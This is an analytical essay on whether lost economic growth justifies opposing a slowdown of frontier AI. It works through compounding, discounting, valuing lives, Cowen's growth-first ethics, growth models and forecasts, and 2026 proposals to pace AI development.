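# Lost economic growth as an argument against slowing AI

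## The argument and what it takes to judge it

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the goods and services an economy produces. In the United States it has been roughly 2 percent a year per person for 150 years, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Most economists take about that rate as *baseline growth*, the growth to expect without AI. Many people think AI will push growth higher. Many also fear that AI more capable than today's could wipe out humanity or permanently escape human control, and some of them want to slow its development. The argument from lost growth against slowing AI is that it would reduce growth, that the missing growth would have compounded for generations, and that the loss can therefore outweigh the benefit of a lower chance of disaster.

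Here, a *frontier slowdown* means a policy that delays or limits developing AI more capable than today's, while people keep using existing AI. A *catastrophe* means either human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Jones, whose models of this trade-off are the best known, considers only extinction.

Séb Krier made a short version of the argument in June 2026, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reposted. Krier leads policy development and strategy at Google DeepMind, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's profile *Séb Krier*. Tyler Cowen, one of the blog's two writers, has long held that growth should come before nearly every other social aim. Krier started from the economist Matt Clancy's estimate, in *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, that a single year of very slightly faster American growth is worth about a trillion dollars.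 Krier wrote that talk of pausing AI made him think of the value that would be lost over time, the poverty that would last longer and the people who would die because medical advances came late. He accepted that a delay might be worth considering in some circumstances, but said the evidentiary bar for one "should obviously be pretty high".

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. AI will raise the rate of economic growth.
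2. Growth compounds, so a difference that looks small in one year becomes large over decades.
3. Slowing AI forgoes some of that growth.
4. The forgone growth is worth more than the fall in the risk of catastrophe that the slowdown buys.

If all four hold, slowing AI does more harm than good.

The first three premises establish only that a slowdown has a downside, and someone can accept all three and still want to slow down. Jones (2025), for example, recommended a very heavy tax on the chips that train AI models in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, while conceding that it would delay the cures he hopes for. So the conclusion depends on premise 4. Krier does not quite assert that premise, but puts a burden of proof in its place.

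That is a more modest claim, but it can't replace the comparison, because how high the bar should be depends on how much would be lost through each kind of mistake. An unnecessary pause would lose some years of faster growth, while a catastrophe that a pause would have prevented would lose everything that would have come after it, and no later policy could undo it. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman on this asymmetry, in which the best policy can be to adopt a powerful new technology later when its harms are partly irreversible. Someone worried about extinction could as easily demand a high bar for going ahead. Clancy's estimate doesn't help set the bar either, because it values progress in general and doesn't include any danger from it.

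### Compounding and the other ideas the argument uses

*Compounding* means that each year's growth builds on the year before, so that the gains themselves grow. Take a person who uses $40,000 worth of goods and services a year, roughly the American average in Jones's 2023 paper. At 2 percent growth that becomes $80,000 after about 35 years. At 10 percent, the rate Jones assumes for a world in which AI is a spectacular success, the first doubling takes about seven years, and after 35 years the person has around $1.1 million a year, 28 times the starting point. (Dividing 70 by the growth rate gives a fair guess at the doubling time.)

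A *lasting* difference in growth rates compounds into an enormous difference in income, but a one-off change leaves a gap that stays the same in percentage terms. If growth runs at 2.1 percent for one year and then returns to 2, the same person is about 0.1 percent richer than they would have been, and is still about 0.1 percent richer 35 years later. The gap grows from $40 to $80 a year only because incomes have doubled. Clancy likens this to a runner who sprints briefly, returns to the old pace and stays ahead. Krier's example is a one-off change. A slowdown in AI could have either effect. A permanent ban would hold growth down for good, whereas a temporary pause would set the economy back by a fixed number of years, provided AI then developed as fast as it would have done without the pause.

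The $40,000 in that calculation is *consumption*, the goods and services a person uses in a year, such as rent, groceries and haircuts. Economists prefer it to total output as a measure of living standards. A new data centre, for example, adds to output in the year a company builds it, but it doesn't raise living standards until people use what it provides. Output is also much larger than consumption, with American income per person at around $90,000, more than twice the consumption figure.

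An extra dollar of consumption does less for people the more they already have, which economists call *diminishing marginal utility*. Jones illustrated this in his talk by saying that he doesn't need a fourth flat-screen television or a third iPhone. The elasticity of marginal utility, written γ (gamma), measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. At γ = 1, a 1 percent gain in consumption is worth the same to a cleaner and to a surgeon. At γ = 2, it is worth a tenth as much to someone who consumes ten times as much. This counteracts the effect of compounding, because the faster AI makes people rich, the less each further gain is worth to them.

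*Discounting* means giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026), which British officials use to appraise public projects, sets a standard rate of 3.5 percent a year. At that rate, if a new railway line will save a commuter £100 in 20 years, that saving counts as about £50 today.

The Treasury attributes 2 points of the 3.5 percent to the expectation that people will be richer by then, so the £100 will mean less to them. This is diminishing marginal utility again, and an analyst who has already allowed for it through γ would count it twice by including these 2 points. The other 1.5 points cover impatience and the chance of some unforeseen disruption. An extra year of life does not become less valuable as incomes rise, so the Treasury discounts health effects at only 1.5 percent. At that rate, a benefit 20 years away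 keeps about three quarters of its value.

To put a price on survival, economists usually start from the *value of a statistical life*, which they derive from what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, for instance when they buy a smoke detector. In an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Mortality Risk Valuation*, 100,000 people are each willing to pay $100 to cut their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. On average one fewer of them would die that year, and together they would pay $10 million, which is the value of a statistical life. This is not what anyone would pay to escape certain death, and the EPA stresses that it does not put a price on any particular person's life. Official figures vary somewhat. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which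 is adjusted yearly for prices and incomes, now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

Such a figure allows lives and consumption to be counted in the same sum. Jones uses $10 million for a 40-year-old with perhaps 40 years left, which comes to $250,000 for each year of life, or about six times what an average American consumes in a year. Applying this figure to AI stretches the evidence, which concerns tiny risks (the EPA says its rules typically lower a person's risk of death by at most 1 in 1,000 a year). People who worry about AI often have whole percentage points in mind, and nobody has observed what consumers pay for a lower chance of extinction.

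### Six quantities

With these pieces, one can calculate whether premise 4 holds. Suppose, using two invented numbers, that the slowdown costs the same 40-year-old a fixed $400 a year for 40 years, which is 1 percent of average consumption today, and lowers their chance of dying in a catastrophe by 1 in 1,000. At $10 million per statistical life, the added safety is worth $10,000. The lost consumption adds up to $16,000, so the growth argument holds. But most of that loss lies years ahead, and discounting it at a constant 3.5 percent a year reduces it to about $8,500, which is less than the safety is worth, so the argument fails. If the slowdown lowers the risk by only 1 in 2,000, the safety is worth $5,000 and the argument holds even with discounting.

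The number of people affected does not change the result of a calculation like this. As Jones shows, everyone shares in the growth and everyone bears the risk, so population multiplies both sides and cancels out. The result depends on six quantities.

1. *The growth AI would add.* Jones's 10 percent is deliberately generous. At the other end, Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a commentary on Jones's latest essay, stresses the parts of the economy that AI cannot easily speed up and that hold back the rest. If AI adds little growth, slowing it loses little. Nor can a defender of the argument freely combine enormous growth with negligible danger: Jones observes that the AI most able to transform living standards is also the AI most likely to threaten human survival.

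2. *The share of that growth a slowdown would lose.* This is less than all of it, because a frontier slowdown leaves existing AI in use and businesses would go on finding things to do with it. A commenter on the essay *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* expected growth comfortably above 5 percent a year even if AI stopped getting more intelligent at its 2027 level. Suppose that is right, and that unrestrained AI would have brought 10 percent. Then at least 3 of the 8 extra percentage points would survive the halt.

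3. *The elasticity of marginal utility, γ.* Small changes in it have startling effects. In one of Jones's examples, moving γ from 1 to 2 cuts the total risk of extinction worth running from about one in three to 4 percent, with nothing else altered.

4. *The value put on survival.* The value of a statistical life reflects what living people would pay to protect themselves, and leaves open what weight to give to people not yet born. Krier's point about late medicines belongs here as well. If advanced AI would cure diseases, then a slowdown costs lives as well as consumption, and diminishing marginal utility gives no reason to mark those lives down.

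5. *The discount rate.* A high rate shrinks the distant fruits of compounding, but it also shrinks the distant future that a catastrophe would destroy. At a rate of zero the second effect takes over entirely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on how much extinction risk a society should tolerate, gives the reasoning: a human future that never ends has infinite value, one that ends at any date has finite value, and so no amount of growth can make up the difference.

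6. *The fall in risk.* What counts is the change a slowdown brings about, which may be far smaller than the danger itself. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent without a slowdown and 9 percent with one, the slowdown has bought a single percentage point, and only that point belongs on the scales against the lost growth. If the same danger simply arrives five years later, it has bought five years. Jones's simplest model does not capture this, because in it a society can stop using the AI and face no further risk at all.

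## Check the ethical claim that growth should come first

It makes sense to ask whether growth deserves the moral weight that the argument gives it before estimating any of these quantities. The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) that it does, and that a society should maximize the rate of sustainable economic growth while respecting human rights. Whether this rule condemns any slowing of AI, as it first appears to, depends largely on what "sustainable" means.

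### How Cowen gets to growth

*Stubborn Attachments* starts from an old problem in economics and philosophy. Almost every policy makes some people better off and others worse off, and it is hard to say how much of one person's gain makes up for another's loss. In *The Case for the Longer Term*, the opening essay of a Cato Unbound debate about the book in January 2019, Cowen argues that the weighing is easy when one society is much richer than another. Nearly everyone would do better in Denmark than in Burkina Faso, or in Denmark today than in the Denmark of 1930. In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (2018), he suggested that one society is obviously better than another if its standard of living is three to five times as high.

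Cowen argues that if a much richer society is better, people should favour whatever brings one about, which over time means growth. After 55.5 years, two extra percentage points of growth a year make income three times what it would otherwise have been. If the United States had grown one percentage point a year more slowly from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have lived about as well as Mexicans did. Cowen adds that well-being doesn't matter less merely because it comes later, though he doesn't object to companies discounting their cash flows.

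Cowen counts more than GDP as wealth, including leisure, the state of the environment and social goods that official figures miss. He also limits the rule that growth should come first by recognizing rights, so some acts, such as torturing and killing babies, are wrong however much growth they would bring. But he calls rights a placeholder in the argument and doesn't work out their scope. Someone could therefore accept the whole book and still object that AI companies have no right to put everyone's life at risk without their consent.

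Cowen argues that people should put growth first as a rule, without exceptions, rather than judge each case separately, because every exception leaves the distant future enormously worse off. This counts against the claim that a single short pause in AI would do no harm.

### Whether it matters to be richer still

In the Cato Unbound debate, Joshua Kim, a sociologist at Dartmouth College, accepted the power of compounding but argued that it weakens the case for putting growth first. Kim pointed out that even at slightly under 2 percent growth, American output per person would rise from about $60,000 to about $90,000 by 2050. If our grandchildren will be far richer than we are anyway, why give things up to make them richer still? Kim would rather trade some growth for better community colleges and a higher minimum wage.

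Cowen replied that wise spending on education raises growth, so the two aims conflict less than Kim supposed. He also said that we should consider the whole world, and that growth helps the poor most, so Kim's grandchildren are not the people with the most to gain. This second reply seems better to me, but it works only if the gains from AI reach poorer countries.

Cowen concedes part of Kim's point. He says that once people are comfortable, a utilitarian, who counts only welfare, has "good but still modest reasons" to want more wealth. A pluralist, who thinks several things are good in themselves, has much stronger reasons. Richer societies make more discoveries and more art, and let more people enjoy them. Cowen thinks their workplaces are also kinder and more tolerant. A pluralist values all this even when it makes nobody happier. The fourth television in Jones's example is worth little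 because its owner already has three, but it doesn't follow that the next discovery in biology is worth less than the last. So a pluralist can agree that people tire of extra consumption and still deny that extra wealth soon stops mattering.

But pluralism favours speed less clearly than it favours growth. Extinction would end discovery and art along with happiness, whereas a pause would only delay some of them. A pluralist also has reason to ask what the growth consists of. When Wiblin imagined harmless drugs that made life ten times more enjoyable, Cowen answered that such a life might be no better, because people would be pursuing pleasure at the expense of everything else. By the same reasoning, a boom in AI entertainment might not make life better.

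Agnes Callard, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, found Cowen's argument strange because it begins with the startling premise that people a thousand years from now count as much as we do, but ends by telling us to work hard, look after our families and guard against nuclear war. Her explanation was that we can't know what will help people so far away, so the best we can do is keep things roughly as they are. Cowen objected that his view is more radical. He wants governments to spend much less on the old and much more on the young, and he sees no reason to think that present policies already maximize sustainable growth. If Callard is right, the book offers little support for rushing into anything as disruptive as advanced AI.

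Their sharper disagreement was over whether lives can be weighed against each other. The book suggests that a new life makes up for some of the value lost when another ends. Callard answered that one human being can't replace another. Cowen said that governments have to choose between states of society, and that nobody could rank those states without some way of comparing lives. Callard replied that people can choose without such comparisons. She discusses one-page outlines with her students but refuses to read their drafts, because she has decided how much she owes each student, and she made that decision without ranking their minds.

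This matters for AI because the argument from lost growth adds lives and consumption into one sum. If Callard is right, that sum is suspect whether or not it favours slowing AI. Cowen's view also has an awkward consequence, because if later lives partly make up for lost ones, the deaths that Krier fears from delayed medicines count for somewhat less.

### Why growth has to be sustainable

Cowen said the weakest point of the book is the worry that progress doesn't last. If societies tend to slide back after they advance, the lasting benefits that justify the rule are an illusion. In the interview he supposed a 63 percent chance of progress and a 37 percent chance of decline, and said that progress would still dominate the calculation. But he accepted that maximizing growth is no longer the right aim in one case, when civilization may well end quite soon, because the argument then can't rely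 on a long future.

The word "sustainable" is there for this reason. When Wiblin asked why Cowen wanted to raise growth rather than stop it from falling to zero, Cowen answered that the rule already covers both. The book's main questions include how to make civilization more stable as well as how to raise growth. Earlier drafts said much more about existential risk (threats to the survival of humanity or civilization). Cowen cut that material because other authors had covered it, but told Wiblin that he had never repudiated it. He also thinks that growth and stability usually go together, since a poor country is easy to conquer and can't pay for the science that might one day stop an asteroid.

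They may not go together. Eli Dourado, an entrepreneur and the most sympathetic of the three respondents, illustrated the problem with a gamble that had equal chances of immediately tripling the world's wealth and destroying civilization. On average, wealth would rise by 50 percent. Dourado assumed that Cowen would refuse the gamble and asked what principle explained the refusal. Perhaps society should reject any gamble that could destroy civilization and otherwise go by the average. Or perhaps it should put a number on its aversion to risk, in which case somebody has to choose the number.

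Cowen picked neither, saying that he places "special weight" on the costs of extinction and would turn down a double-or-nothing bet on the galaxy even at odds of 51 to 49 in his favour. He also admitted that the book has no solution for cases where growth and safety conflict, and said that his arguments apply best to the range of outcomes that current growth trends make possible. An AI that might bring 10 percent growth or extinction is well outside that range. Refusing a bet at 51 to 49 also doesn't settle whether to accept one at 90 to 10 or 99 to 1, and much of the disagreement about AI is over odds like these.

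### Applying the rule to a slowdown

If AI would raise growth from 2 to 4 percent a year for good, a permanent ban would leave people about a third as rich after 55.5 years as they could have been, which is Cowen's own example in reverse. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* goes further, arguing that AI able to replace human labour would eventually drive nearly all growth, and compares pausing AI now to pausing electricity in 1880. If the danger is small, a permanent ban is wrong under Cowen's rule.

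If AI develops after a one-year pause as it would have done without one, people end up about 2 percent poorer in every later year than they would have been. That gap is far smaller than the one between Denmark and Burkina Faso, and it is no longer obvious that the richer society is better whatever else differs between the two. Cowen could answer that 2 percent of all future income is still a colossal amount, which is true, but extinction would eliminate all of it. Even if well-being rose in strict proportion to income, which is a very generous assumption to growth, the pause would be worth having if it cut the chance of extinction by about 2 percentage points. Giving extinction any special weight lowers that figure.

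A remark of Cowen's lowers it much further. Wiblin asked whether technology could make human life a hundred or a thousand times better. Cowen doubted it, but thought we could make life "twice as good and quite a bit longer". If we ignore the longer lives, we can assume that AI would double the quality of life immediately and that humanity has another 300 years (Cowen expects centuries, not tens of thousands of years). A one-year pause then costs one year of the improvement, or 1/600 of the future's total value. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.2 percentage points would justify the pause.

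The same ceiling gives a different result for a permanent ban. If life without advanced AI would never improve, the ban gives up the doubling altogether, so judged by expected value it makes sense only if AI is more likely than not to kill everyone. But allowing AI when the risk is just under 50% is nearly the double-or-nothing bet that Cowen refuses.

### What Cowen says about AI

Cowen opposes slowing AI, but mostly for reasons other than lost growth. In 2018 he was wary of at least one powerful new technology, genetic engineering. He told Wiblin that if civilization is on an acceptable path and an event possibly more important than nuclear weapons is coming, "probably we should be more worried than cheering". He doubted that governments could regulate it well. He also said that, with modern technology in general, we can't slam on the brakes without going off the cliff, but he was rejecting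 a return to a society of hobbits, which is much more drastic than slowing frontier AI.

By 2023, Cowen was more willing to go ahead. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, an essay first published on Marginal Revolution, Cowen (2023) argues that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press, so any specific prediction, including extinction, is unlikely to come true. To readers who wouldn't board a plane without knowing whether it could land, he answers that staying on the ground is not an option, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. He concludes that "We should take the plunge." He still supports work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it.

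For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* accepts that the plunge into AI has begun but says that people can still do a lot to make it safer. It adds that Cowen had also thought recent AI progress was unpredictable, and that the people who predicted it correctly are the ones now worried about controlling AI. Not knowing what AI will do is not a reason to hurry, especially for someone who gives extinction special weight, and slowing frontier AI does not mean stopping all change.

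Cowen made a more useful claim for his side in a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives (2023) republished that November. He wrote that AI is more likely to lower existential risk overall than to raise it, because better science would help against dangers such as pandemics. If so, growth and safety don't conflict, and his rule favours speed. But he conceded that there is no scientific way to measure whether total risk goes up or down, and the claim fits poorly with his view that nobody can predict these things. The same column mentions a Stanford economist's study, presumably Jones's 2023 paper, and Cowen wrote that "you still end up pretty scared" after weighing the danger against the productivity gains, as the study does.

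The column also argues that markets would show signs of alarm if investors expected doom, and that worried people should bet on a crash. Cowen was still making this challenge in 2026. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that the investment advice he hears from people worried about AI is mostly to buy. They expect AI to become enormously powerful before it becomes deadly, so they agree with the optimists about how to invest.

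Cowen's other objections are political. In EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he said that people worried about AI are too ready to reduce freedom and strengthen the state over an uncertain risk. A March 2026 column listed on The Free Press' *Tyler Cowen* page warns that if the American government slows AI, the country's enemies won't follow. Cowen also sees a benefit in staying ahead. In The Long Game's *AI With a Western Soul* (2026), he called the Western outlook of the smartest AIs arguably the biggest soft-power win in history. In August 2026, he answered "Not much" when a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow AI.

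These objections are serious, but they concern whether a slowdown would work and how it would affect liberty and American power. They would be about as strong if growth had no special moral standing. Cowen's own growth forecast is modest. According to a summary of his May talk on the blog New Savanna (2026), he expects AI to raise growth from about 2 to about 2.5 percent a year. He also called AI "plan A" for stabilizing public debt, which echoes his warning to Wiblin that slow growth would wreck the budget and leave less for science. Still, if AI adds only half a percentage point to annual growth, a one-year pause would lower later income by about 0.5 percent. Under the generous assumption used above, the pause would make up for that loss if it cut the chance of extinction by half a percentage point.

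## Estimate how much growth AI would add

Cowen's half a percentage point a year is near the low end of a wide range of estimates. Jones's May 2026 slides for Stanford alumni include a simulation in which American growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. After hearing Jones speak, the blogger Bayesian Investor replied in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that growth would be at least 30 percent by then. At the low end, Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade.

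Much of this disagreement among forecasters is about how far the rest of the economy can speed up along with AI, rather than how clever AI will become. Cowen, for example, says he is about as optimistic about the technology as the people he hears from, many of whom work on it.

### Why better AI might add little

Making almost anything takes many different tasks, and skipping one can ruin the result. A builder who gets perfect drawings in a second still has to wait for the concrete to set. Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of one of them leaves total output finite. The tasks that improve slowly are then bottlenecks, or "weak links", that limit how fast total output can grow.

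*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a preliminary paper, gives a simple formula for the gain in output when machines become infinitely productive at some tasks. If those tasks account for a share *s* of the economy, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − *s*)) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). Software is about 2 percent of the American economy. At σ = 0.5 the power is 1, so free and unlimited software would make the country about 2 percent richer. At σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain is under 1 percent. The gain is small because firms would use far more software but would still need nurses and electricians as much as before.

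The same formula can be applied to a much bigger change, in which AI does all cognitive work, the kind someone could do remotely on a computer. About two thirds of GDP goes to workers, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for cognitive work. If AI did all of it with infinite productivity, output would rise by a little under 20 percent at σ = 0.3. Spread over 20 years, that would add nearly 0.9 percentage points a year to growth, which is more than Cowen expects but far below 10 percent. The result depends heavily on σ, and output would rise by half at σ = 0.5 and more than triple at σ = 0.75.

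Computers are the best precedent for the low forecasts. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet economic growth stayed at 2 percent. In his San Francisco Fed talk, Jones said the share of GDP paid to computers had fallen over 25 years, from about 3 percent to 2, because prices dropped faster than use grew.

Cowen (2025) reaches his number less formally, and calls it "very much a guess" in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*. One of his reasons for expecting a relatively slow take-off is that if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, patients would still have to wait for regulators to approve them. Another is that new technologies spread slowly (electricity arguably took up to 40 years). He also thinks that inefficient sectors tend to take up a growing share of the economy as the efficient ones get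 cheaper. In May 2026, he estimated that government, higher education, healthcare and nonprofits make up 40 to 50 percent of American GDP, and he expected them to adjust very slowly (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*).

However, AI could be adding to growth even if the rate stayed at 2 percent. Jones suspects that ideas keep getting harder to find, so the economy needed electricity, antibiotics and computers just to keep growing at the same rate. AI might be the next such invention. Without it, growth might fall below 2 percent, so slowing AI could reduce growth even if AI never produced a boom.

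### How growth could reach 10 percent or more

The high forecasts start from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. A million workers can all use the same vaccine design, while they would need a million laptops. Jones argues that long-run living standards therefore depend on the total number of ideas, which depends on how many people are looking for them. He estimated in his 2023 paper that getting growth of 10 percent this way would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast as it does now. Human populations can't grow that fast, but a company with enough chips can run another million copies of an AI researcher.

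In his talk *AI in Research & Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones says that AI arguably matters most in research, because faster research could change the growth rate itself. Better AI in a laboratory can speed up improvement everywhere, including in AI, while in a shoe factory it makes shoes cheaper.

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, writes an equation for the extreme case, in which research needs no people. The flow of new ideas equals the amount of capital (machines and computers) multiplied by the stock of existing ideas raised to a power φ (phi). More ideas raise output, some of that output buys more machines, and the machines find more ideas. If φ is above zero, so that past discoveries make new ones easier, growth can explode. But Jones and Tonetti, drawing on earlier research, set φ at −2, meaning discoveries get much harder as they pile up. With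 that value, growth in Jones's equation would explode only if machines took over the production of goods as well as research.

A growth *singularity* in these models is a date at which income becomes infinite. Steady growth never produces one, because every doubling takes the same time, which is 35 years at 2 percent growth. But if the first doubling took 35 years and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 70 years. Nobody will literally have infinite income, since, as Conversable Economist points out, AI won't create more land or natural resources. Jones said in SIEPR's 2024 article *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* that 10 percent growth would be just as good as a singularity, because we would all be as rich as Bill Gates.

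### Both mechanisms in one model

Jones and Tonetti combine the feedback from ideas with the drag from weak links and run the model twice. In the first run AI continues the historical pattern of automation. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and people in 2060 are just 13 percent richer than they would have been if growth had never accelerated. In the second run, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. (The 13 percent in Jones's May slides comes from an updated version of this run.)

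Whether growth eventually explodes depends mainly on how fast machines take over the tasks that people still do. The paper's rule of thumb puts the threshold at a fall of about 1.75 percent a year in the share of tasks left to people. Jones and Tonetti start their first run at the historical rate of 1.7 percent, almost exactly at the threshold, and their second at 4 percent. Near the threshold, growth speeds up so slowly that paths just above and just below it look alike for decades.

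Even a few tasks left to people would greatly limit how much AI could raise output. If machines did 95 percent of tasks with infinite productivity and people did the other 5 percent, output would rise only about 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3. After that, growth would fall to the rate at which people get better at their remaining work, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year. Their examples of work that people may keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

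I would not rely heavily on the exact figures. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they call heroic. They estimate that in private business, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks each performs. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum drops to 0.1 points. The fast run starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent per person, but total American GDP grew by about 2.4 percent a year over the five years to 2025. The run's dates for 6 or 10 percent growth therefore look early, unless something changes abruptly. Bayesian Investor expects such a change, with automation coming sooner than Jones allows.

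### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed survey on this question, run between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent about eight hours on the survey on average. They forecast American GDP growth without assuming any particular rate of AI progress, and again under each of three scenarios, with slow, moderate and "rapid" progress. In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. These abilities count only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today.

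| Median forecast of yearly GDP growth | 2025–29, all things considered | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49, all things considered | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

These figures are for the whole economy rather than per person. Official and private forecasters typically expect growth of 2.0 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run. The economists' forecasts are 0.5 to 0.8 points higher, though not all of that gap is due to AI. The economists were also very uncertain. For the late 2040s under rapid progress, they typically gave growth a one in ten chance of falling below 1 percent and a one in ten chance of exceeding 7 percent.

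The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average. That estimate dates from before most of 2026 and is already out of date. Their forecast of 3.5 percent growth in that scenario should hold up better, because it assumes the rapid progress happens, but it is also more surprising. If robots could cheaply do most physical work, many of the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model would be gone, so 3.5 percent makes sense only if businesses and governments are very slow to adopt the technology. The respondents did mention slow adoption, along with ageing populations and shortages of infrastructure. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long run mainly because they had different views of how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they expected it at different times. So even dramatic progress in AI won't by itself settle the disagreement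 about growth.

The sample has weaknesses. About 3 percent of the 4,866 experts invited completed the survey. The economists who responded were younger and less cited than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists. Reweighting for experience and location barely changed the results, but it can't correct for people who answered because they already found AI interesting.

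### What the economy shows so far

The clearest effect of AI in the economic data is investment in AI. Simone Lenzu, an economist at the New York Fed, reports in *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) that the major AI firms committed roughly $300 billion to capital investment in 2025, about 1 percent of American GDP. In the third quarter, capital investment by the largest technology firms exceeded what their operations brought in, which had never happened before.

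Spending on data centers raises measured GDP growth only while that spending is rising. If a company spends $100 billion more on data centers this year than last, and buys everything domestically, it adds about 0.3 percentage points to growth. If its spending stays level the next year, it adds nothing to growth, and if it cuts back, growth falls. A lasting gain has to come from what people do with the data centers, so projecting the building boom forward as permanent growth overstates what AI adds.

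There is much less evidence of productivity gains. Lenzu wrote in May that much of the borrowing behind the boom depends on productivity returns "that have not yet materialized". They may still come. Firms that adopt a major technology first have to reorganize, retrain people and rebuild their systems, so measured productivity can dip before it rises, a pattern economists call the *productivity J-curve*. Real gains can also be too small to see in total output. Jones mentioned claims that AI had already made programmers 25 percent more productive, but because their sector makes up 2 percent of the economy, that would be a one-time gain of only about half a percent in output.

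Evidence on adoption is mixed too. Karger and colleagues cite American data in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13 percent relative to other workers. A Danish study found a similar decline, but it wasn't strongly linked to whether a firm had adopted AI. These findings don't rule out either low or high estimates of growth. Lenzu notes that current estimates run from a few percent of GDP over a decade to considerably more if AI speeds up innovation.

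### Fast growth and high risk go together

As Jones observed, faster growth from AI and a higher chance of catastrophe probably go together, so we shouldn't estimate growth without considering the risk. One possible reason comes from the weak-links model, in which the tasks that still need people limit growth. An AI that replaced people in all of those tasks could run an economy without our help. It could make everyone rich, but it would also be much harder to stop if it went wrong.

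Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI either adds half a percentage point to growth and carries a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, or brings 10 percent growth and carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Someone who weighs 10 percent growth against a 0.1 percent risk is combining the benefit from one scenario with the risk from the other. An analyst has to compare growth with risk within each scenario, then weight the results by how likely each scenario is.

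But modest growth doesn't guarantee safety. Jones points out in his 2026 essay that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm, since breaking a single link can do great damage. An AI that is superhuman only at software engineering might add very little to GDP and still help someone hack the financial system or a virology lab.

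## Work out how much of that growth a frontier slowdown would lose

A slowdown loses only the growth that depends on the AI it holds back. It could affect four activities: training stronger general models, running existing models, adapting them to particular jobs, and building narrow systems that do one kind of task, such as driving a car or predicting a protein's shape. Every frontier slowdown restricts the training of stronger models, but proposals differ in how long they would restrict it and how much they would interfere with the other three activities.

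### What current proposals would stop

One of the best-known proposals of 2026 is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in case the world needs to buy time. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, so the proposal would reduce growth only if governments later used the tools.

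Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants to slow down now, but he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress. In his November plan for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He instead proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve its successors. Customers could still use the new model during that period. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Anthropic will start with a voluntary wait of 14 days.

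*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how long these waits would delay AI, using figures from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. If companies observed the 60-to-90-day wait for every improvement from January 2027, AI able to do nearly all white-collar work would arrive about 3.5 to 5 months later. The 14-day wait would delay it by about four weeks. These figures are medians of very wide ranges.

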